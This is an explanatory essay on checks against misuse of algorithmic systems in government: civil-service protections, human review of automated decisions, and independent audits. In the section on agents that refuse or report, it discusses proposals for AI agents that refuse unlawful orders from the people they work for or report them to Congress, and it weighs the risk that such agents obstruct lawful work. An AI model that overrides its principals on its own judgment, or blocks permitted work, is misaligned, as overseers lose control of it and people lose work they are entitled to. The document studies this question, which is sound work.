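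Michaels concedes that civil servants sometimes lack impartiality, professionalism or courage, and that some scholars consider the unelected bureaucracy the most dangerous part of an agency. OPM goes further in *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), arguing that a president must be able to carry out an agenda that voters endorsed, free from "unaccountable bureaucratic resistance". It also says agencies can hardly ever dismiss anyone. OPM's *Questions and Answers on Schedule Policy/Career Final Regulations* (2026) reports that the health department, with 90,000 employees, removed only five, four and seven tenured career staff for poor performance in three successive years. Some poor performers may have resigned first, but it would be surprising if so few deserved to be removed.

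Elected leaders have a strong claim to obedience when their orders are lawful. This counts more heavily against secret obstruction than against open refusal, because others can overrule an official who refuses in writing, with a legal reason, or assign the work to someone else, while an official who deliberately loses the files makes the decision alone. Leaders could help by putting their own orders and reasons in writing. The director would probably be unwilling to sign an order that mentioned the election, even if they would sign one that mentioned the gang.

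### The 2026 rule on career posts

The US government has acted on the argument that officials should obey. In February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management issued a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for federal career jobs that influence policy. Agencies can dismiss employees in these jobs at will and no longer have to give them advance notice or a chance to respond. The employees also lose the right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that reviews dismissals.

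About 94% of the 40,500 public comments on the proposal opposed it. Comments aren't votes, and campaigns can produce them in bulk, but Michaels's third rival did object strongly, and OPM still kept the central provisions. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) gives an estimate of 50,000 people affected. *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the president's first order, in June, covered about 8,000 people and gave agencies a week to reclassify them. By August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*).

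The Schedule Policy/Career rule keeps some safeguards. In *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule* (2026), Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, tells agencies to keep hiring on merit, forbids them to demand loyalty pledges and requires them to adopt policies against retaliation. Staff can still report wrongdoing to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, though the president has dismissed many inspectors general.

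But protection from retaliation is now much weaker. The statute that protects officials who refuse illegal orders excludes policy-influencing posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). The reclassified staff therefore seem to depend on an executive order and each agency's own rules for that protection. They can't take retaliation claims to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such claims for other federal staff, and must use an in-house process instead (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*). According to a critical commentary in the National Law Review, the agency's head or chief lawyer will judge complaints against the agency. An analyst who lost her job for refusing the district order would have to persuade the director's superiors that the dismissal was retaliation.

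Ordinary caseworkers might not be reclassified, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the government reads "policy-influencing" broadly enough to include work with unpublished policy proposals. That reading could cover the people who set a fraud model's threshold, and they hold much of the discretion that caseworkers lose when an agency automates.

Courts may still narrow the president's power. In October a federal judge, Jesse Furman, ruled against a separate set of dismissals that the administration claimed the Constitution directly authorized. He wrote that accepting this argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner (2026), in *Judge*). A lawsuit against the rule itself was also under way, and Justice Connection (2026), in *OPM's Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees' Constitutional Rights*, describes its brief supporting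 the challenge. In November Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from 2027, and unions hoped legislators would restore their bargaining rights (Wagner (2026), in *Post-midterms, federal unions push for pay raise, restoration of bargaining rights*).

### Agents that refuse or report

If fewer people can refuse, developers could try to build refusal into the software. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. Such an agent could draw on far more law than a caseworker knows and would have no career to protect. Every copy would also tend to give the same answer, so a director refused by one copy couldn't easily find another that agreed.

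The district order shows how hard this would be in practice. Changing a threshold is usually legal, and this change is wrong because of the director's motive. A caseworker may have heard the director complain about the election result, but an agent may see only the new threshold and a false story about a gang. An agent that refused every suspicious-looking order would also obstruct directors who gave the same order for honest reasons.

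The agent would also need an authoritative source on what the law requires. If it defers to the government's own lawyers, a convenient legal opinion will be enough to make it comply. The Lawfare agenda lists growing reliance on such opinions among its concerns, along with government attempts to make AI companies remove safeguards against misuse. Seipel's point about reprogramming also applies, because one update could remove the refusals from every copy at once, whereas a director has to replace 200 uncooperative caseworkers one by one. A legislature could forbid agencies to buy agents that lack these safeguards or to modify agents to remove them, but someone outside the agency would have to test the agents after every update.

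A more modest design would have the agent pause a doubtful order and send it to a lawyer whom the director can't dismiss. The lawyer could ask for the evidence about the gang and, if it was sound, let the order proceed. A mistaken refusal would then delay a lawful policy by a few days instead of blocking it.

The Lawfare agenda also asks whether government AI could report automatically to Congress. For the district order, the software could notify a legislative committee whenever someone set a different threshold for one district than for the rest, which wouldn't require it to make any legal judgement. The director could get round this by adding postcodes to the model, so the rule would also have to cover changes to the data.

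The number of reports is another problem. If each of the 445 high-impact systems in the federal inventory produced ten reports a year, Congress would receive 4,450, or about 18 every working day. A committee that the president's party controls may not read them. The software could also notify the district's representative, whose constituents are about to receive 255 extra letters.

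## Human review of individual decisions

In human review, a person looks at one case and decides whether the software got it right. Most of the people whom institutions employ to check an algorithmic decision system do this work. Their job is narrower than that of an official who can protect thousands of claimants at once by refusing to change a fraud threshold. Human review works as a check only if the reviewer can change the result.

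The hypothetical benefits agency could arrange human review in three ways. Caseworkers could decide every claim themselves and treat the fraud score as advice. They could instead confirm or reject each flag that the software raises. Or the software could stop payments automatically, and caseworkers would open a file only when the claimant complained. An outsider can't easily tell the first two arrangements apart, because a caseworker signs the decision in both. But a caseworker can confirm a flag without forming an opinion of the claim, which the first arrangement requires.

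### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A benefits agency would more likely rely on an authorising law, which may permit automated decisions for fraud monitoring, according to the regulation's preamble.

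The word "solely" seems to let an institution avoid the rule by paying someone to press a button after each score. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the lending decisions.

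The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have had to give OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA could have said that it had made no decision, and the lender didn't know how the score worked. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person concerned never invokes it.

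The ruling depends on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An institution therefore has to count how often people depart from its scores to tell whether those scores are decisions, because its organisation chart won't show this. The ruling doesn't specify how often people must depart from a score before it stops being decisive. The case also involved two separate companies, so it is less clear how the ruling would apply to an agency whose caseworkers sign off its own scores.

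The European Commission has since proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from a general ban. The member states' first compromise draft dropped the change, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

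### Article 14 of the AI Act

The current text of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

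So the legislators knew about the main weakness of human review, but awareness of it helps only a little. The article doesn't require anyone to test whether reviewers catch errors, though a regulator could perhaps interpret the word "effectively" as requiring such tests.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can deprive people of their liberty. The Act's preamble also allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, but two colleagues who look at the same blurred photograph will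 often make the same mistake.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

The best-known critique of such rules is *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), which surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

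According to Green, these policies all let governments use algorithms that would otherwise seem too risky, on the condition that a person oversees each decision. This works only if the person can tell when the algorithm is wrong, and Green argues that people mostly can't. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favor release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

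He also argues that this is to be expected, since an agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do. The agency then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

Green concludes that rules requiring human oversight can do harm, because they reassure people about systems that nobody should be using. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, because the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, finding that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the judge's freedom to ignore it isn't enough to justify using it.

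The rules also shift blame downwards. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Finally, Green argues that even perfect reviewers couldn't justify a system whose purpose is unjust, and might make it harder to oppose.

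Green's argument depends mostly on the claim that people can't review decisions effectively, and the evidence on that is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. His advice that an agency should improve or stop using a system that needs frequent overrides is also too simple for fraud detection. Because fraud is rare, most flags will be wrong even with a usable model, so the hypothetical agency should expect frequent overrides. His argument does show that the agency must not treat a flag as an accusation.

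Instead of blanket rules, Green proposes that an agency first justify its system in writing. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A well-tested algorithm could make most decisions that follow clear rules. People alone should make decisions that need discretion if the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless experiments showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. The agency would run these experiments before launching the system, ideally with members of the public first and then with its own staff.

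The agency would then publish its report and wait for public approval. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology. A council can refuse, though it may also approve a harsh system because voters dislike the people it flags. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the notice-and-comment procedure, which is much weaker because an agency must consider the public's comments but makes the final decision itself, as OPM did with its rule on career posts. The requirement for experiments is probably the more valuable half of the proposal, since it would make the head of an agency show that the reviewers catch errors before promising the public that they will.

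### What reviewers do with a wrong score

Green acknowledges one study with contrary findings. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores the risk in each case from 1 to 20 and labels some of the riskiest as mandatory investigations, which staff can drop only with a supervisor's approval. The tool then miscalculated some inputs, so staff saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how staff responded, with data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

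The staff investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those given that label by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others.

This was not a controlled experiment, and a label counted as "mistaken" if the corrected data didn't support it, which doesn't prove that the child was safe. Most of the scoring errors were small, so investigating many of the 57% may have been reasonable. Still, the staff clearly used information that the score had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the staff could open the original records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. Staff hired later may not do as well.

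*Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, describes three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In the first, 605 people were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, 904 people followed it more readily when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, whatever its source. The researchers call this selective adherence. It did not appear among the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, which took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

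An average clearance rate can hide selective adherence. Suppose half of the agency's 4,900 wrongly flagged claimants belong to a group that its reviewers distrust. If the reviewers clear 30% of that group and 70% of everyone else, they clear half of the wrong flags overall. Of the 2,450 claimants who remain wrongly flagged, 1,715 belong to the distrusted group and 735 do not.

More recent experiments are less encouraging than Allegheny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. *BiasLab* (2026) summarises a hiring experiment in which people working alone chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When a racially biased AI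 recommended applicants, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Dutch experiments compared an algorithm's advice with an expert's, while the hiring experiment compared advice with no advice. People may follow any confident adviser. If so, they would follow an algorithm no more readily than an expert, but its bias could still spread to everyone who uses it. The effort of overriding the advice probably matters too. Allegheny's staff often dropped mandatory cases even though they needed a supervisor's approval, but they were professionals deciding about children rather than volunteers labelling data.

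Studies of explanations also disagree. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research showing that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, but reduce this overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, a reviewer can take a minute to check a note that a claimant declared $900 while the payslip shows $1,400, but a note that the claimant's "earnings pattern resembles known fraud" is harder to check and may only make the flag seem better founded.

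Language models are good at writing notes of the second sort. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that the models' fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged the answers of an AI that is right most of the time, and it found that giving these people useful help is hard. By contrast, most of the flags that the agency's reviewers see are wrong. Managers could tell the reviewers this, but it might make them careless about the real frauds.

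Language models used in place of human reviewers can also be swayed by earlier errors. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change an AI reviewer's verdict even when the reviewer could inspect the evidence directly. Attempts to suppress the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections.

### Ten minutes for each flag

If the agency's caseworkers spend ten minutes on each of its 6,500 flags, the review takes about 1,083 hours a year. A full-time employee works roughly 1,600 hours a year, so one person could do it in about two-thirds of their time. The benefit depends on how well the reviewer separates wrong flags from right ones.

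| Reviewer | Flags overruled | Honest people still accused | Frauds let go | Share of accused who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 4,900 | 0 | 75% |
| Makes no mistakes, but sees only the one in ten honest claimants who complain | 490 | 4,410 | 0 | 73% |
| Clears half of the wrong flags | 2,450 | 2,450 | 0 | 60% |
| Clears half of all flags at random | 3,250 | 2,450 | 800 | 75% |
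| Clears 90% of the wrong flags and 5% of the right ones | 4,490 | 490 | 80 | 24% |

A reviewer who clears half of the wrong flags spares 2,450 people, but another 2,450 remain wrongly accused, which is more than the number of frauds. This reviewer still protects five times as many people as a perfect one who reviews only the cases people complain about. Green similarly objects to review on request because people must ask for help after the decision has already harmed them, and many don't know how.

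The table also shows why the number of overrides is a poor measure of review. Some official guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding. By that standard the reviewer who clears flags at random looks more independent than the one who clears half of the wrong ones, yet only lets frauds go as well. A better measure is

$$d = o_w - o_r$$

where *o<sub>w</sub>* is the share of wrong flags that the reviewer overrules and *o<sub>r</sub>* the share of right flags. It is 0 for the reviewer who confirms everything and also for the one who clears flags at random, 0.5 for the one who clears half of the wrong flags, and 0.85 for the best reviewer in the table. In Allegheny, staff overruled 43% of the mistaken labels and fewer than 34% of the correct ones, so *d* was above 0.09. The agency could estimate it for each caseworker by planting files whose answers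 it already knows.

### What a reviewer needs

Ten minutes may be too little to read a payslip, ring an employer and hear the claimant's explanation. Spending an hour on each flag would take 6,500 hours, the work of about four full-time caseworkers. An agency that would otherwise need 200 people to process its claims should be able to afford that. The greater danger is that managers keep cutting the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when a person must approve each case, approval degrades into rubber-stamping as the volume grows.

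Targets can push caseworkers to confirm flags even when nobody intends it. Suppose confirming a flag takes ten minutes but overruling one takes 25, because the caseworker has to write out reasons and find a supervisor. In a seven-hour day, a caseworker who confirms everything finishes 42 files. If about three in four flags are wrong, a caseworker who gets every file right finishes fewer than 20. With a target of 30 files a day, the agency will reprimand the more accurate caseworker. Requiring the same written reasons for either decision would remove most of the difference in time.

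The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system. Someone who reads only the score and the software's summary of the file can't tell that the summary left out a hospital letter, for example. The claimant is often the best source. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about human oversight concentrate too much on the official's judgement and too little on whether the person affected has room to understand and question the decision. A phone call before the agency stops a payment would help the official judge the case and give the claimant a chance to understand and question the decision.

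Reviewers are also less likely to over-rely on an AI's recommendation if they decide before seeing it, according to the research in *Trusting the Tool*. This is hard to arrange at the agency, because caseworkers know that any file sent for review has been flagged. The agency could mix in an equal number of randomly chosen unflagged files, and reveal which were flagged only after the caseworker had written down an opinion. At ten minutes a file, this would double the work to about 2,167 hours, but it would also give caseworkers a chance to find about 28 of the 400 frauds that the system missed.

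A reviewer with time and good information still needs the authority to clear a claimant without asking the fraud unit, whose targets depend on the flags. Payments should normally continue until the review is finished, or the claimant will bear the cost of every delay. The agency also has to protect reviewers who disagree with the software. A caseworker who clears someone who later turns out to be a fraud can be identified from the file, but if a caseworker confirms a wrong flag and the claimant gives up, nobody finds out, so confirming is safer for the caseworker. Managers could correct this by rechecking a sample of confirmed flags as carefully as they investigate the frauds that reviewers missed.

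Even with all of this, a reviewer can only clear one claimant at a time and can't correct a model that keeps flagging honest people with irregular earnings.

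## Independent audits

An external audit examines a system, or how an institution manages it, against stated criteria and ends in a reported finding. The auditors work outside the institution and don't answer to its leaders. Reviewers who clear one claimant at a time never see all 4,900 wrong flags together, but an auditor with the agency's records could, and might notice how many of those claimants have irregular earnings. External auditors provide information that a check needs, but they can seldom order anyone to act on it, so someone else usually has to.

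### What auditors examine and who invites them

A governance audit at the hypothetical benefits agency would examine how people manage the fraud model, much as the agency's internal auditors do when they read approvals and test reports. An audit of outputs would compare the results for different groups of claimants, which auditors can do without knowing how the model works. Engineers would audit the model's inner workings by reading the code and inspecting the training data, perhaps looking for a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum calls the work on outputs an empirical audit and the work on code a technical audit.

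An agency can pass one kind of audit and fail another. Its paperwork could be perfect while its model flags one ethnic group twice as often as any other. An audit of the model's outputs would reveal that gap but might not explain it. A technical audit of Australia's Robodebt software might have found that it worked as designed, even though the debts it raised were unlawful.

Auditors differ in who authorizes their work. Firms and agencies hire some auditors, while public audit offices examine government bodies under their own legal powers and usually report to the legislature. Journalists, academics and campaigners often investigate without permission.

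*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains the conventional labels for audits. A company conducts a first-party audit of its own products, a customer or the customer's contractor conducts a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. But a third-party audit may be hard to distinguish from a first-party audit if the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and has no duty to respond.

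Raji and colleagues credit uninvited outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries, although by convention their work doesn't count as auditing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how it performed on different demographic groups. It began to do so after an outside study, *Gender Shades*, and found that some people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Outsiders also take legal risks. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

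Uninvited auditors can still have more effect than invited ones. In November 2024, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that a model at Sweden's Social Insurance Agency disproportionately flagged some groups for benefit-fraud investigations. The agency stopped using the model only after the country's data protection authority became involved in June 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The journalists had the information and a reason to publish it, but they lacked the authority's legal powers.

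### What each level of access reveals

How much auditors can establish depends largely on what they can see.

| Access | What auditors can do | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Read the inventories, statistics and notices that the institution publishes | Whether it has left anything out |
| Queries | Submit invented cases and watch how the score changes | How many real people resemble those cases |
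| Code and data | See which facts affect the score, and rerun the model | What officials do with the score |
| Decision records | Compare scores, decisions and outcomes for real people | Anything that nobody recorded |

Public outputs may not even reveal whether a system exists. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed that they did so, and for 74% the reviewers couldn't tell from public information whether they did.

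With query access, an auditor could send the benefits agency's model 500 pairs of invented claims, identical except that one claimant in each pair has steady earnings and the other has irregular earnings. If the claim with irregular earnings nearly always scores higher, the irregular earnings must be the reason, since nothing else differs. But the auditor wouldn't know how many of the agency's real claimants have irregular earnings.

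Source code can show auditors how a system calculates scores, but not how staff use them. It won't show, for example, that one office telephones people with high scores while another stops their payments. In January 2026 the French family benefits agency, CNAF, published the source code of its current scoring algorithm, according to Solidaires, a trade union federation that belongs to a coalition suing the agency. Such code isn't necessarily hard to analyse. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) reported that the government algorithms it examined "were not black boxes" and that auditors could analyse them.

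Only decision records connect the score to what happened to people. They are also useful to auditors who don't have the code. An auditor with a complete list of flags and investigation results could count the 4,900 wrong flags without knowing anything about the model.

Whatever access auditors are given, they can't assess a system's results if nobody recorded them. Dutch police use a program called iTrechter to search sensor data, such as number plates recorded by motorway cameras, for patterns that may indicate crime. Officers decide which matches, or "hits", to pursue. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined how a team that works on major roads used the program, and published its findings in May 2026 in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*. The team kept no record of what its hits led to, so the auditors couldn't establish how many hits officers had followed up, or how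 many of those had produced anything. Access to the program's code wouldn't have given them this information.

Partial records can be worse than none if auditors treat them as typical. Suppose the benefits agency recorded the outcome of only 2,000 of its 6,500 flags, and 1,200 of those were wrong. An auditor might report that 60% of flags are wrong. But if caseworkers write up frauds more often than false alarms, the other 4,500 flags will look different. Depending on how many of those were wrong, the true share lies somewhere between

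$$\frac{1{,}200}{6{,}500} \approx 18\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1{,}200 + 4{,}500}{6{,}500} \approx 88\%$$

The actual figure is 75%. The auditor can't discover this from the 2,000 records alone. Someone would have to reopen a random sample of the other files.

### Fifty men and forty women

Audits of hiring software usually compare how often different groups advance. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so for women it is

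$$\frac{0.40}{0.50} = 0.8$$

Under the "four-fifths rule", American federal agencies generally regard a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. This is only a rule of thumb, so an employer above 0.8 may still be discriminating, and one below it may have a lawful explanation.

One more rejection would have put the women's ratio at 0.78, and one fewer at 0.82. A result that depends on a single applicant is obviously fragile, and the usual formula for the margin of error shows how fragile. For the ten-point gap between the two rates, the 95% margin is

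$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{100}} \approx 0.14$$

or about 14 points. The data are compatible with software that favours men by 24 points and with software that favours women by four. Expressed as an impact ratio, the range runs from roughly 0.59 to 1.09. This sample can't distinguish bias from chance.

Larger samples narrow the margin, but they also expose a weakness in the four-fifths rule.

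| Applicants in each group | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio | Gap, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 10 points, ± 14 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 10 points, ± 4 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 45% | 0.9 | 5 points, ± 1.4 |

The employer with 10,000 applicants of each sex comfortably passes the rule. But chance is a very poor explanation for its gap, and 500 more women would have advanced if their rate had matched the men's. An audit should therefore report the number of applicants and the margin as well as the ratio.

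The impact ratio can also hide a large difference in rejections. If software advances 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity, but women are five times as likely to be rejected. Even a gap that chance can't explain doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the groups may differ in some qualification that the job requires. An auditor would have to examine the applications to find out whether they do.

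### New York's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The audit must give impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

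The law sets no passing score, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination law would still apply. The city was relying on publicity, expecting that applicants could avoid employers with bad results and that employers would press vendors to improve.

That plan requires applicants to find the audits. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 students to search for them as a job-seeker would, for up to half an hour per employer. The students checked 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample may not represent the whole city, but it includes many large firms of the kind that use hiring software.

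Despite the low numbers, employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can buy identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The words "principal basis" give American federal agencies a similar way to avoid coverage.

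Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where no audit can be found and an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer may use no algorithmic tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have posted the report on an obscure page. It may also have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had done this.

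Such an employer might be acting rationally, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. If employers with bad results don't publish their audits, the published results will be better than those of the tools in use as a whole. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, while auditors in the companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule.

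Gerchick and colleagues assembled a larger collection of audits, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central archive and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 116 audits, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is more consistent with the earlier study than it looks, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, and a single low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%.

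The more serious problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants were the majority. The auditors left them out of the ratios, as the law allows.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, giving women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the extremes by supposing that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. If *n* is the group's known applicants, *s* the number of them who advanced and *x* the number of unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate lies between

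$$\frac{s}{n + x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s + x}{n + x}$$

The women's rate could therefore be anywhere from 30% (45 out of 150) to 63% (95 out of 150). If the men's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. The published ratio of 0.9 passes the four-fifths rule, but the tool could in fact clearly fail it or favour women.

Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants were of unknown race or sex, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that its assumption is deliberately extreme. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Many reassuring results would therefore not hold under a plausible change in the missing data, but neither figure means that the tools were biased.

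Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law permits "test data" when an employer has too little history for a statistically significant audit. In some cases, auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results provided no information about the tool. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers. JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies posted audits of the vendor HireVue's tools that seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses, so readers couldn't tell how any one company treated its own applicants.

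For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to count how many people in each group score above the median, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 90 of them are men, the ratio that matters to applicants, women's interview rate divided by men's, is 0.11.

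Local Law 144 made public evidence that employers had previously kept to themselves, and neither study could have been done without it. But the law is a weak check on any particular employer, because the employer largely decides whether the law applies and may ignore the audit's result. The city's complaint-based enforcement did little to make up for this.

### Public audit offices

A public audit office can examine agencies without their invitation, and those agencies can't replace it with a more agreeable auditor. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote one in consultation with government organisations. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the Court then used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms from nine organisations to audit.

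The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all the basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). One of the three was the system that decides whether people are medically fit to drive, so an agency can automate a consequential decision and still manage it properly. Many of the failures were mundane. Six organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check a crime-forecasting system for bias. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that assesses passport photographs and couldn't verify for itself that the algorithm worked correctly.

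Most of these findings are about governance. They show where an agency might be treating people wrongly, but not how many people it has treated wrongly. The Court also warned against assuming that an agency can simply switch off a flawed algorithm. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

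The minister responsible for digitisation promised immediate action, but the Court found the responses from the police and the migration service worrying. It couldn't compel either organisation to change and had to ask the responsible minister to press them.

The 2026 audit of iTrechter tested another police system against 48 risks. The police managed most of them well or partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had never carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires, and their procedure for approving profiles did not cover the risk of indirect discrimination. They had also been planning for five years to replace the ageing software. Members of parliament sent the Court written questions about its findings, whereas an employer that publishes a bias audit in New York faces no comparable questioning.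 The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) records the questions to the Court.

The same round of Dutch audits included the customs service, which uses an algorithm to help inspect sensitive goods passing through the country. The Algemene Rekenkamer (2026) called for improvements to the algorithm. It also found that nobody could properly establish how far the inspections help to prevent misuse of the goods abroad. As with iTrechter, the auditors could judge how the organisation ran its system more easily than whether the system was effective.

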